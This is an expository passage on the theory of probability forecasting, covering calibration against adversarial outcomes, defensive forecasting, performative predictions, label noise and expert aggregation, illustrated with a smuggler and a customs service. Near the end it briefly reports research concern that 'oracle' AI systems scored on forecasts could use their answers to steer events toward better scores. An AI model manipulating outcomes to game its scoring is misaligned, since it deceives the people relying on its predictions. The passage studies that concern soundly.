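Calibeating a clerk under the Brier rule doesn't guarantee calibeating her under other rules, even if both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart's counterexample uses the ten nights in the table. The boat lands on nights 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Ben says 0.2 on the first five nights and 0.8 on the last five. A fifth clerk, Eve, says 1 on nights 1 and 9, 0 on nights 2 and 10, and 0.5 on the other six, and the boat lands on three of those six.

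| Rule | Ben's average loss | Eve's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Brier (yes/no) | 0.1600 | 0.1500 |
| Logarithmic | 0.5004 | 0.4159 |
| Spherical | 0.1754 | 0.1757 |
| Right-or-wrong | 0.2000 | 0.3000 |

Both clerks have a calibration part of zero under every rule, so these figures consist entirely of refinement loss. Eve's average loss is 0.6·L(0.5), because she is uncertain on six nights and certain on four. Ben's loss is L(0.2) every night. Eve has the lower loss when L(0.2) is more than 60% of L(0.5), which depends on the shape of the Bayes risk curve. The ratio is 64% for the Brier rule and just under 60% for the spherical rule.

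Eve could have done much better by looking at Ben's forecasts. When she says 0.5, the boat lands on all three nights when he says 0.8 and on none of the three nights when he says 0.2. Together, their forecasts correctly separate all ten nights into those when the boat lands and those when it doesn't.

Foster and Hart's repair uses *joint binning*, which requires the new forecaster to be calibrated on each combination of her own forecast and the reference forecaster's, rather than on her own forecasts alone. This works under all bounded scoring rules.

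1. The split into two parts also holds for the finer groups, so her loss under any rule is the calibration part plus the refinement part of the joint groups.
2. By the square-root inequality, if the joint calibration part is small under the Brier rule, it is small under every bounded rule.
3. Splitting groups more finely never raises the refinement part, because the Bayes risk is concave. The joint refinement part is therefore at most the reference forecaster's.

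She can meet the requirement by running a separate calibrated procedure for each number the reference forecaster posts. This takes more data, since each procedure runs on only some of the nights, but a user who has her forecasts then gains nothing in the long run by also consulting the reference forecaster's, whatever the user's costs.

Two other groups extended calibeating beyond the Brier rule in 2026. Fichtl and colleagues observe that you can calibeat any forecaster by running a low-regret method separately for each number the forecaster posts. Their imaginary-nights version of the running frequency has low regret under many scoring rules at once, including the logarithmic rule, so it calibeats under all of them. They report that Chen and colleagues independently found the same reduction and showed that the limits on low-regret forecasting carry over to calibeating.

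A less demanding goal is to become calibrated while scoring almost as well as the original forecasts. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Sun (2023) achieve this in *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability* for strictly proper rules whose losses change gradually. Over T rounds, the forecaster can hold both the average calibration error and the average regret relative to the original forecasts to order T^(−1/3), or reduce the regret to order T^(−2/5) and accept a calibration error of order T^(−1/5).

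### Why calibration is possible at all

No deterministic method can stay calibrated against the smuggler, who can again compute each forecast and do the opposite. The boat lands every night the forecast is 0.3 and no night it is 0.7, so each forecast value differs by at least 0.5 from the actual frequency of landings on the nights the service posts it.

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who randomizes can guarantee calibration against any opponent who must choose the outcome before seeing her draw. Their technical report came out in 1991, but Hart (2023) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

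Hart found a short proof in 1995, using the minimax theorem. In the proof, the error is the average distance between each night's forecast and the frequency of landings on the nights with that forecast. The service may post only the N values 1/(2N), 3/(2N) and so on, where N is a whole number. If N is 10, these are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.

1. Suppose the service knows the smuggler's whole strategy, including how he reacts to past forecasts. It can then work out the probability that he sails tonight, and it posts the nearest of its N values.
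2. Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N), so it adds at most 1/(2N) to the average error.
3. Chance adds the rest. On n nights with the same forecast, the number of landings differs from the sum of the nightly probabilities by at most about ½·√n on average. The smuggler can't make these deviations pile up, because each night's surprise averages zero given everything that came before.
4. Over all N values the deviations total at most ½·√(N·T), with equality when the service uses every value equally often. After T = N³ nights that is N²/2, or 1/(2N) per night.
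5. So the service has a reply to any strategy it knows that keeps the expected error to 1/N or less after N³ nights.
6. The season is a game with finitely many nights and finitely many choices on each. By the minimax theorem, a service with a good reply to every known strategy also has a single random strategy that does as well against all of them, without knowing which one it faces.

An error of 0.1 therefore takes 1,000 nights, and an error of 0.01 takes a million.

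The proof shows that this strategy exists but gives no practical way to find it. In principle the service could solve the whole game, but a strategy must include a forecast for every possible record, and before the last of 1,000 nights there are 2^999 possible records of landings alone.

Other proofs lead to algorithms. Hart considers the simplest to be a 2021 procedure he devised with Foster, which hedges between neighbouring forecasts. Suppose the boat has landed more often than forecast on nights when the service said 0.35, and less often than forecast on nights when it said 0.45. The service posts one of the two at random, with odds chosen so that the expected harm to one record roughly offsets the expected gain to the other, whether or not the smuggler sails.

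### The price in nights

Researchers usually compare methods by their *total calibration error*. This is the sum, over each number the service posts, of the absolute difference between the actual number of landings and the number its forecasts implied. By Hart's bound, this total need not exceed about T^(2/3), and known algorithms reach the same rate. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, explains this rate as a compromise between two sources of error. If the service uses m different values, rounding adds error of up to order T/m and chance adds up to order √(m·T), and the two balance when m is about T^(1/3).

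The classical rate of T^(2/3) stood for over two decades. In 2025 Dagan and colleagues proved that some method does better, but their proof didn't give the new exponent. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent, 0.66294. Over a million nights, ignoring constants, that lowers the bound on total calibration error from 10,000 to about 9,500.

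Both improvements come from offsetting old errors instead of only avoiding new ones. Suppose the boat has landed on more than 40% of the nights when the service said 0.4. If the service knows that tonight's probability is 0.3, it can post 0.4 again, which reduces the surplus of landings by 0.1 on average. If tonight's probability is above 0.4, posting 0.4 would increase the surplus on average.

Dagan and colleagues turned this into a board game, adapting an earlier one by Qiao and Valiant. The board is a row of cells, each representing a small range of probabilities. One player points to an empty cell. The other may erase any minus signs to its left and any plus signs to its right, then writes a plus or a minus in the cell. A plus stands for a surplus of landings at that cell's forecast and a minus for a shortage. The second player wants as few signs as possible left at the end. Dai and Fishelson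 found a strategy that leaves at most order n^0.0083·t^0.9575 signs after t rounds on n cells, and they converted it into a forecasting method. Their argument lets the forecaster see the smuggler's probabilities and then applies the minimax theorem, so again there is no practical algorithm.

Zhang's July 2026 paper gives an efficient algorithm whose calibration error grows as T to a power below 2/3, by an unspecified amount. The algorithm plays the same board game using its own estimates of the probabilities, and adds a layer that corrects for errors in those estimates. It is efficient in the sense that its running time is polynomial in T, but that running time is T^3.5 times a logarithm, or about 10^15 steps for 10,000 nights, before constants.

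A smuggler who tosses a fair coin every night already forces a total error of order √T on any forecaster over T nights. Qiao and Valiant raised this lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021, and Dagan and colleagues later raised it to T^0.54389. Ji and Gu (2026) note in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that the newer bound holds even if the opponent fixes all the outcomes in advance. The true exponent therefore lies between 0.54389 and 0.66294. For a million nights, T raised to these exponents is about 1,800 and 9,500. For a gentler measure that treats nearby forecasts as nearly the same, Ji and Gu established that the best achievable error is of order √T.

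### Low swap regret for less

A user may not care about calibration errors that never change what she does. Suppose the service posts each of the values 0.01, 0.02, up to 1.00 on 100 of 10,000 nights, and the frequency of landings differs from each value by 0.1. The total calibration error is 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000. A user with a threshold of 0.5 chooses wrongly only when the forecast and the frequency lie on opposite sides of 0.5, which can happen only for forecasts within 0.1 of it. Even if the frequency differs from all those forecasts in the direction of 0.5, her swap regret is only 100.

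Hu and Wu (2024), in *Predict to Minimize Swap Regret for All Payoff-Bounded Tasks*, build on an example of this kind. By the decomposition into threshold rules, a regret bound that holds for every threshold user also holds, up to a constant, for every user with bounded stakes. The service can therefore use a fine grid of about √T values, as long as each value's error is at most about 1/√n when the service has posted it n times. They give an efficient randomized algorithm that achieves this. In expectation, the largest swap regret of any user with bounded stakes is then at most of order √T·log T.

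By the T^0.54389 bound, no method can guarantee a rate this fast for the total calibration error. The rate also almost matches the √T rate for U-calibration, although U-calibration compares the user only with a single fixed forecast. However, if you ignore constants and use natural logarithms, √T·log T drops below T^(2/3) only after about 24 million nights.

Low swap regret for everybody still implies calibration, only at a slower rate. Hu and Wu show that if C is the total calibration error and S is the largest swap regret of any user with payoffs between 0 and 1, then

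(C/T)² ≤ S/T ≤ 2C/T

In the example, C/T is 0.1, so S/T must be at least 0.01. Swap regret of order √T·log T therefore guarantees only that the calibration error is at most about T^(3/4). An auditor who reads a forecast of 0.7 as "seven times in ten" may find it quite far off for a long time, even though no individual user has much regret.

Smoother rules allow even faster rates. *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (Luo, Senapati and Sharan, 2025) measures calibration error by the divergence of the logarithmic rule, so this error equals the swap regret under that rule. The paper proves that one method keeps the error to order T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, when the outcomes are fixed in advance. The same forecasts keep swap regret to the same order under the Brier rule and every other bounded rule with a smooth enough Bayes risk. The method places forecast values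 closer together near 0 and 1 because the logarithmic divergence rises steeply there.

This method's guarantee for threshold users is only about T^(2/3), which is worse than Hu and Wu's. The proof, like Hart's, uses the minimax theorem and doesn't construct the method. Luo and colleagues also give an explicit algorithm, which reaches the T^(1/3) rate when the error is computed from the probabilities with which the service draws its forecasts. For smooth bounded rules, it also reaches that rate with high probability when the error is computed from the forecasts the service posts.

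## When the outcome is chosen after the forecast is seen

Suppose the customs service posts its forecast at noon. The smuggler reads it, then sails if the posted probability is below one half and stays home otherwise. Every forecast is off by at least 0.5, so over T nights the total calibration error is at least T/2, and the Brier loss is at least 0.25 a night. Dawid and Oakes used this example in the 1980s against deterministic forecasters.

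Low regret under every proper rule is also impossible. If a user acts when the forecast is at least c, and the smuggler sails exactly when it is below c, she is wrong every night. If he sails on a fraction f of the nights, her average loss per night is f·(1 − c) from misses plus (1 − f)·c from false alarms. She could have avoided the misses by always acting, or the false alarms by never acting, so her regret per night is the larger of the two losses, which is at least c(1 − c). For a threshold of 0.5, that is at least T/4 over a season of T nights.

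Drawing the forecast at random doesn't help if the smuggler can see it before he acts. Suppose the service tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51. If the smuggler must decide first, a user with a threshold of 0.5 is right half the time whatever he does. If he sees the forecast first, he can make her wrong every time. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, compare this to a two-person zero-sum game. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random is the best plan, but it doesn't help once the other player has seen your hand. A good plan that involves no randomness works just as well after he has seen it.

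### Guarantees that never needed a secret

The running frequency is a plan of that kind. Its Brier regret is at most 0.25 + ln T on every sequence of outcomes, including any sequence the smuggler produces. Under the rule above, the boat lands every other night, and the Brier regret is only 2.9 over 10,000 nights, although a user with a threshold of 0.5 is wrong on every night.

The regret bound still holds when the smuggler reads the forecasts, but it no longer shows what another policy would have achieved. The best fixed forecast for this season is 0.5, but only for the outcomes that occurred. If the service had posted 0.5 every night, the smuggler would never have sailed. A fixed forecast of 0 would then have had no loss, and the service's regret would have been 2,500. Vovk, in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, says that this kind of theory treats the forecaster as a "small" decision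 maker, whose choices don't affect what happens later.

### Counting nearby forecasts together

Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, call forecasts "leaky" if the opponent can see them before choosing the outcome. They argue that the usual calibration test is too sensitive to small differences between forecasts. In their example, a forecaster says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. She is badly calibrated at both numbers, but it rained on 90 of the 300 days, so her forecasts are exactly right when rounded to 30%.

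*Smooth calibration* allows for this. One common version multiplies each night's error, y − q, by a weight g(q) between −1 and 1 and adds the results. The weight may not change by more than the forecast does, so forecasts of 0.2999 and 0.3001 get almost the same weight. The smooth calibration error is the largest total any such g can produce. In the rain example it is about 0.02, while the ordinary calibration error is about 100.

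A forecaster can pass this test even against the smuggler who sails only when the forecast is below 50%. If the forecaster posts 50.01% on odd nights and 49.99% on even ones, the boat lands on half the nights, and every forecast is close to 50%. Foster and Hart prove that some deterministic method is smoothly calibrated against any opponent, including one who reads the forecasts.

Their 2021 paper simplifies the proof and proposes a stricter goal, *continuous calibration*. Each night's error is split among several overlapping bins, in proportions that change gradually with the forecast. A forecast of 0.32 might put 80% of its error into a bin for 0.3 and the rest into a bin for 0.4. The forecaster is continuously calibrated if the average error shrinks to zero for every such set of bins. The proofs for hidden random forecasts use von Neumann's minimax theorem, while those for visible forecasts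 use theorems about fixed points, which are points that a function maps to themselves.

### A method with a short proof

*An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a method simple enough to run by hand. It limits the *distance to calibration*, the total amount the season's forecasts would have to change to become perfectly calibrated.

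1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal steps, and open an account for each of the m + 1 grid values, starting at zero.
2. Each noon, find two neighbouring values such that the lower one's account is zero or negative and the upper one's is zero or positive. Post either value.
3. If the boat lands, charge the night to the upper value, and otherwise charge it to the lower one. Charging a night to a value adds that value minus the outcome to its account.

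Step 2 always succeeds because the account for 0 is never positive and the account for 1 is never negative, so the sign must switch somewhere between them.

If the boat lands, the service charges the upper value, whose account was zero or positive, and the charge is zero or negative. If it doesn't, the service charges the lower value, whose account was zero or negative, and the charge is zero or positive. Either way the account moves towards zero or overshoots it by at most 1, so no account is ever more than 1 from zero. With m + 1 possible values, the charged values have a total calibration error of at most m + 1. The service learns which value to charge only after it posts a forecast, but each posted number is within 1/m of the charged one. So the distance to calibration is at most T/m + m + 1, which is 2√T + 1 when m = √T.

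If the service forecasts for 10,000 nights in steps of 0.01, its total distance from perfect calibration is at most 201, or about 0.02 a night, even if the smuggler reads every forecast.

### Why the square root of T is the limit

A smuggler who tosses fair coins to decide whether to land can't force an error of order √T, even though chance alone makes the number of landings in T tosses stray that far from T/2. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (Qiao and Zheng, 2024) shows that a forecaster who knows the coins are fair can adjust her forecasts slightly to offset past errors, and her expected distance to calibration then grows only like a power of ln T. For a cleverer opponent, the paper proves a lower bound of only order T^(1/3), which left a gap between that bound and the √T that forecasters could achieve.

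Ji and Gu have since closed the gap. Their opponent tracks S, the number of landings so far minus the sum of the forecasts. He sails with probability ½ + S/(4r), where r is √T/3, so he is more likely to sail when S is positive. If S reaches r, he lands for the rest of the season, and if it reaches −r, he sails for the rest of the season. In either case, the service can never bring S back toward zero.

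To keep S small, the service must bias its forecasts to offset it. When S is positive, the true probability is above one half, and the service must forecast higher still. When S is negative, it must forecast too low. Over the season, its high forecasts are too high and its low forecasts too low, and a smooth test with weight ½ − q now detects this pattern. Whatever the service does, its expected smooth calibration error is at least 9√T/155.

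The opponent in this proof doesn't see the night's forecast, and Ji and Gu convert him into one who fixes all the outcomes in advance. A smuggler who reads the forecasts can do at least as much damage, so √T is the right rate for all three kinds of adversary. The constants in the upper and lower bounds are still far apart. For 10,000 nights, the lower bound on the smooth error is 5.8, while the method above guarantees at most 402.

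### Who tosses the coin

No visible forecast, even a smoothly calibrated one, can protect a user with a sharp threshold. Against the smuggler, a user who acts when the forecast is 0.5 or more is wrong every night, although every forecast is within 0.0001 of her threshold. Foster and Hart argue that the loss is minor because a user near her threshold hardly minds which action she takes. That is true if the forecasts are the real probabilities, but against the smuggler they aren't.

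She can fix this herself by randomizing near the threshold. Suppose the probability that she acts rises gradually from 0 at a forecast of 0.45 to 1 at 0.55. When the service posts 50.01%, she is about equally likely to act or not, and her expected loss is about 0.25 whether or not the boat lands. Foster and Hart give other arguments for randomizing near a threshold, including that it lets her learn the loss from each action without losing much. Here it also stops the smuggler from predicting her action from the published forecast, but only if the smuggler can't see the result of her randomization before deciding whether to land.

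### Defensive forecasting

The method that Noarov and Roth adapted for machine learning began with *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005), which tests forecasts by betting against them. A gambler called Skeptic starts with a capital of 1. If the service posts p, he may buy or sell any number of tickets at price p, each of which pays 1 if the boat lands, as long as he never risks going into debt. If the landings followed the forecasts, he would have at most a one in 100 chance of ever multiplying his capital by 100, so if he does, the forecasts are discredited.

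Now let Skeptic commit himself first. Before each forecast he announces a function S(p), the number of tickets he will buy at each price, with negative numbers for sales. If S is continuous, the service can always stop him from winning. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, put the steps in this order:

1. If S(1) is zero or positive, post 1. Skeptic pays 1 for tickets that can't return more than 1.
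2. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, post 0. Skeptic gives tickets away.
3. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it is zero somewhere in between. Find that point by repeatedly halving the interval, and post it. Skeptic doesn't bet.

His capital changes by S(p)·(y − p), which is never positive under these choices, whichever outcome follows.

Here is one round. On the first night the service posted 0.3 and the boat landed, an error of +0.7. On the second it posted 0.6 and the boat stayed away, an error of −0.6. Skeptic bets that errors will recur near the forecasts where they happened before, so he weights each past error by its similarity to the new forecast, e^(−25·(difference)²):

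S(p) = 0.7·e^(−25(p − 0.3)²) − 0.6·e^(−25(p − 0.6)²)

S(0) is 0.074 and S(1) is −0.011, so the service looks for a forecast between 0 and 1 where S is zero, and finds it at 0.460. Skeptic makes no bet at that forecast. If the service posted 0.3 again, Skeptic would buy 0.637 tickets, the smuggler would sail, and Skeptic would win 0.446. If it posted 0.6, Skeptic would sell 0.526 tickets, the smuggler would stay at home, and Skeptic would win 0.316.

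Perdomo and Recht turn this into a bound on the size of the errors. They multiply the two errors from every pair of past nights together and by the similarity of the two forecasts, then add up the products. Each night this total changes by 2·S(p)·(y − p) + (y − p)². The first term is never positive and the second is at most 1, so after T nights the total is at most T. A service that always posted 0.5 while the boat always landed would have a total of T²/4. They point out that the bound holds even when the outcomes are chosen with full knowledge of the forecast.

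Vovk and colleagues show that forecasts chosen this way drift towards 0.5 against the smuggler who sails only when the forecast is below one half. The forecasts are still wrong every night, but an observer who can measure them only to finite precision can't tell that they are.

The guarantee of passing a test means little if the test is weak. Perdomo and Recht also consider a test that only compares the average forecast with the average outcome. The service can pass it by posting last night's outcome as tonight's forecast, because the two averages then never differ by more than 1/T. If our smuggler sails whenever he reads 0 and stays at home whenever he reads 1, the service still passes, but its Brier loss is 1 every night, the worst possible.

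### Keeping up with experts in public

Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, uses a better test to get a stronger guarantee. K experts advise the service each night, and the test tracks the sum over experts of e^(2·(service's total Brier loss − expert's total Brier loss)). The sum starts at K. Vovk proves that if the boat really landed with the posted probability, the sum would not grow on average, whatever the service posted. A minimax argument then shows that some forecast keeps the sum from growing under either outcome. If the service posts such a forecast every night, no single term can exceed K, so its total loss is never more than (ln K)/2 above the best expert's. For the logarithmic rule the margin is ln K. With 100 experts, these margins are 2.3 and 4.6, however long the season lasts.

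Suppose two experts forecast 0.2 and 0.6 on the first night. To keep the sum from exceeding 2, the combined forecast must be at most 0.418 if the boat stays away and at least 0.413 if it lands. Any forecast between these bounds satisfies both conditions, but the plain average, 0.4, is slightly too low.

An expert may even base his advice on the service's forecast, as long as the advice changes continuously with the forecast. For example, he might move the forecast a tenth of the way towards one half. The service will do nearly as well as he does, so its forecasts can't be much too extreme overall.

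Continuity also matters for rivals who use outside clues. Suppose the smuggler controls a clue, such as the exact position of a light on the shore. Vovk shows in *Predictions as statements and decisions* how an opponent can choose each position to encode all the past predictions. At the end of the season, some cut-off separates the light's positions on the nights when the boat landed from its positions on the other nights. A rival who had used that cut-off would have had no loss, while the service lost at least 0.25 a night.

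### Forecasts that change what they predict

Readers can also change the outcome without meaning harm. Suppose people rush to buy concert tickets when they expect a sell-out, so that after a forecast p the concert sells out with probability 0.05 + 0.9p. An honest forecast must equal the probability it brings about, so it must be 0.5, which the literature calls a *fixed point*.

A proper scoring rule can fail to reward honesty when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose a concert sells out with probability 0.05 + 0.9p after a forecaster posts the probability p. The only honest report is 0.5, because only there does the forecast equal the resulting probability. Her expected Brier loss is 0.25 − 0.8·(p − 0.5)², which is highest at the honest report, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.05 if she posts 0 or 1. For example, if she posts 1, the concert sells out with probability 0.95.

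You can see how general the problem is from the Bayes risk L. Write f(p) for the probability after a forecast of p. The expected loss of posting p is the height of the tangent at p above the point f(p), which is L(p) + (f(p) − p)·L′(p). Its slope in p is

f′(p)·L′(p) + (f(p) − p)·L″(p)

At an honest forecast, the second term vanishes. The slope is then zero only if a small change in the forecast doesn't affect the outcome's probability, or if the forecast is at the peak of the Bayes risk. Otherwise, the forecaster gains by moving her report slightly in the direction that makes the outcome easier to predict.

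Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for any strictly proper rule and any p between 0 and 1, the outcome's probability can depend on the forecast in such a way that p is the only honest forecast but another report scores better. They also show that if this dependence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is the best report.

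Setting the slope of the forecaster's expected score to zero shows that her best report misses the true probability by |f′(p)|·|L′(p)|/w(p), where w is the weight function, or by less if the best report is 0 or 1. For the Brier rule, this is the strength of the influence, |f′(p)|, times the distance of the report from one half. Suppose the event has probability 0.6 + 0.25p when she reports p, so that the honest forecast is 0.8. Her best report is 0.95, and the event then has probability 0.8375. In simulations with five outcomes and random linear responses, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10.

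### Tuning the rule

For yes/no events, the formula suggests choosing a rule whose slope L′ is small compared with its weight w at every forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential curves. If L(p) = −e^(kp), the ratio is 1/k everywhere, so a large k makes every best report nearly accurate.

For the concert, k = 45 gives a best report of 0.70 when the true probability is 0.68. The report is accurate but still far from 0.5, because the influence is so strong that a small error allows a large shift in the forecast. Bringing her report down to 0.52 requires k = 450. The rule then puts about 10³² times as much weight on a threshold of 2/3 as on 1/2, and no one could pay a forecaster on such a scale. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

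Even that remedy fails with three or more outcomes. For any given strength of influence, there is a level of inaccuracy that no proper rule can prevent, and when the influence is weak, this level grows in proportion to it.

Giving the forecaster no credit for her influence on the outcome does work. She can choose the report that would score best if the probability stayed where it is now, post it, see how the probability moves, and repeat. For the concert, starting at 0.9 leads to 0.86, then 0.824, and about 0.54 after 22 rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods, and prediction markets with many small traders, also end up at or near honest forecasts. Regret that holds the outcomes fixed is useful here because it gives her no reward for changing them, which is also why it was so uninformative about the smuggler.

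The running frequency works this way, but slowly. If the first concert sells out, the average forecast after 10,000 concerts is still about 0.71. By then it is only about 0.02 from the true probability.

### More than one honest answer

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a newspaper forecast of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after a forecast p is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all honest because each equals the probability it produces. Under the Brier rule, 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected loss of 0.09. Posting 1 makes a run 94.6% likely and has a lower expected loss of 0.054.

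If predicting a bank run can cause one and predicting calm can prevent it, an honest forecaster still has to choose which prediction to make. Oesterheld and colleagues are concerned with "oracle" AI systems, which would only answer questions. A system scored on forecasts that affect the outcome would have a reason to use its answers to influence events. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved in 1954 that a correct public prediction exists if people's reactions vary continuously with the prediction. He thinks the influence is acceptable, because people consult a forecaster in order to act on the answer, but he worries about the forecaster's freedom to choose among several correct answers.

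Heitzig proposes reporting a range fixed in advance by a rule. It is the smallest range that stays correct however readers narrow it down. Under a mild condition, it extends from the probability without any forecast to the honest forecast that repeated updating would reach from there. For the bank, the range is 0.1 to 0.2 if a run would have probability 0.2 without a forecast, and 0.7 to 0.9 if it would have probability 0.7. This takes the choice away from the forecaster, but a score alone can't enforce the rule, because no strictly proper scoring rule exists for ranges taken in isolation.

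### Guarantees by order of play

In the table, T is the number of nights, and "yes" means some method provides the guarantee. "Hidden draw" means the method must choose its forecasts at random and keep each draw secret until the outcome is settled.

| Guarantee for yes/no events | Outcome drawn at random | Fixed in advance | Chosen at the same time | Chosen after the forecast is seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
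| The honest report has the lowest expected loss | Yes | Yes, by the forecaster's own beliefs | Yes, by the forecaster's own beliefs | No |
| One night's Brier loss is at most 0.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some coherent list beats an incoherent one whatever happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the outcome would be the same under both lists |
| Brier regret is at most 0.25 + ln T | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
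| Total Brier loss is within (ln K)/2 of the best of K experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected regret is of order √T under every bounded proper rule | Yes | Yes, with a hidden draw | Yes, with a hidden draw | No, it can be T/4 |
| Average calibration error shrinks to zero | Yes | Yes, with a hidden draw | Yes, with a hidden draw | No, it can stay at 0.5 or more |
| Distance to calibration is at most 2√T + 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
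| A continuous betting test never gains | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

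## Choosing among proper rules when outcomes may be hostile

A customs service that grades its forecasters has to publish one scoring rule before the season begins. U-calibration error covers every bounded proper rule at once, but it describes a whole season, so the service still needs a rule for scoring each forecast. Under any strictly proper rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The rules differ in how well they work when the record contains false entries, when opponents pick the outcomes, and when forecasters are lazy or want influence.

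### One false entry in the record

Suppose the smuggler's boat stays away for 100 nights, but on one of them a lookout mistakes a fishing boat for it and records a landing. Forecaster A gave a landing a probability of 0.0001 every night, and forecaster B gave it 0.05. The table gives their total losses.

| Forecaster | Logarithmic, true record | Logarithmic, one false entry | Brier, true record | Brier, one false entry |
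|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.0001) | 0.01 | 9.22 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B (0.05) | 5.13 | 8.07 | 0.25 | 1.15 |

The false entry puts B ahead under the logarithmic rule, while A stays ahead under the Brier rule. The rankings differ because the two rules measure a forecast's distance from the recorded frequency, 0.01, in different ways.

A false landing replaces ℓ(q, 0) with ℓ(q, 1), so it changes a forecaster's total by L′(q), the slope of the Bayes risk. The gap between two forecasters' totals changes by the difference between their slopes, which is the total weight w over the thresholds between their forecasts. For forecasts of 0.0001 and 0.05, that weight is 0.10 under the Brier rule and 6.27 under the logarithmic rule. To discredit A, someone would have to fake three landings under the Brier rule but only one under the logarithmic rule.

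The logarithmic rule is working correctly here. A difference in logarithmic loss is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and B's forecasts gave the record as written about three times the probability that A's did. If the record is accurate, that is good evidence against A. But only a record with far fewer than one error in ten thousand entries can fairly test a forecast of 0.0001, and few records are that accurate.

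Clipping every forecast to between 0.01 and 0.99 before applying the logarithmic rule, as in the repair of the capped rule, puts A ahead again, with a total of 5.60 to B's unchanged 8.07.

### Labels that flip at random

Bounded rules limit the damage from a false entry, but they don't remove it. Reid and Williamson studied a setting in which every label flips with the same probability α, which is below one half. An event with probability p then appears in the record with probability

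p_α = α(1 − p) + (1 − α)p

If noise flips the outcome with probability α = 0.1, an event with probability 0.9 appears to happen 82% of the time. A rule is called robust at p if some report minimizes the expected loss both with and without the noise. Under a strictly proper rule, the only best report is p without noise and p_α, the probability that the event appears to happen, with it. These differ unless p is 0.5, so strictly proper rules, including the Brier and logarithmic rules, are not robust at any other p.

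Reid and Williamson state the result for proper rules whose losses are convex in the forecast, all of which are strictly proper. It bears on a debate about boosting. Long and Servedio had constructed a simple task that boosting with convex losses solves perfectly on clean data, but on which any amount of label noise reduces its accuracy to 50%. Other researchers then proposed non-convex losses, which did better in experiments. Reid and Williamson point out that a non-convex loss can also be strictly proper, in which case it isn't robust in their sense, so the arguments for non-convex losses need another look. However, Long and Servedio's result concerns the accuracy of yes/no classifications by particular algorithms, while Reid and Williamson's concerns probabilities.

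The threshold rule for 0.5 is robust at every p, because random flips never move a probability across 0.5. Other threshold rules are robust except in a band next to the threshold. If the customs service patrols when the probability is 0.2 or more and a tenth of the labels are wrong, it will patrol needlessly whenever the true probability is between 0.125 and 0.2.

If the service knows the flip rate, it can undo the noise. Bao and Takatsu analyse a correction that multiplies the forecast by the inverse of the matrix of flip probabilities, and it works for any number of outcomes. For a yes/no event where both outcomes have the same flip rate α, the correction replaces a forecast q with (q − α)/(1 − 2α), which turns 0.82 back into 0.9 when α = 0.1. Any error in q grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2α), which is 1.25 for α = 0.1 and 5 for α = 0.4.

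The service can also correct the score and leave the forecasts alone, by charging

[(1 − α)·ℓ(q, y) − α·ℓ(q, 1 − y)]/(1 − 2α)

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. For the 100 nights with one false entry and α = 0.01, the corrected logarithmic totals are 0.01 for A and 5.13 for B, the same as on the true record. But with two false entries, the corrected totals are 9.41 and 8.13, and B is ahead again. The correction relies on flips occurring at the expected rate and independently of the forecasts. Someone who falsifies the record on purpose will violate both conditions, and only a limit on the rule's total weight protects against this.

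### Competing with experts

Defensive forecasting kept the service's total loss within a constant of the best expert's under the Brier and logarithmic rules. Many other rules allow no such constant. The two groups differ in *mixability*, which is defined using Vovk's aggregating algorithm. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (Reid, Frongillo and Williamson, 2014) describes it as follows, for a chosen number η:

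1. Give each of the N experts a weight of 1/N.
2. Each night, post a forecast whose loss, whichever outcome occurs, is at most −(1/η)·ln(A), where A is the weighted average of e^(−η·loss) over the experts.
3. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η·loss), rescale the weights to add up to 1, and repeat.

A rule is η-mixable if step 2 is always possible. Step 2 then keeps a sum like the one in defensive forecasting, but with η in place of 2, from growing, so the service's total loss is at most the best expert's plus ln(N)/η. Vovk also proved that only mixable rules allow constant regret.

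The service may give the experts unequal starting weights. Its regret against an expert with starting weight π is at most −ln(π)/η. Reid and colleagues show that this bound is a divergence between the starting weights and a weighting that puts everything on the best expert, and that other divergences yield similar algorithms. Under the logarithmic rule with η = 1, the method is Bayesian updating, because each expert's weight is multiplied by the probability that expert gave to the actual outcome.

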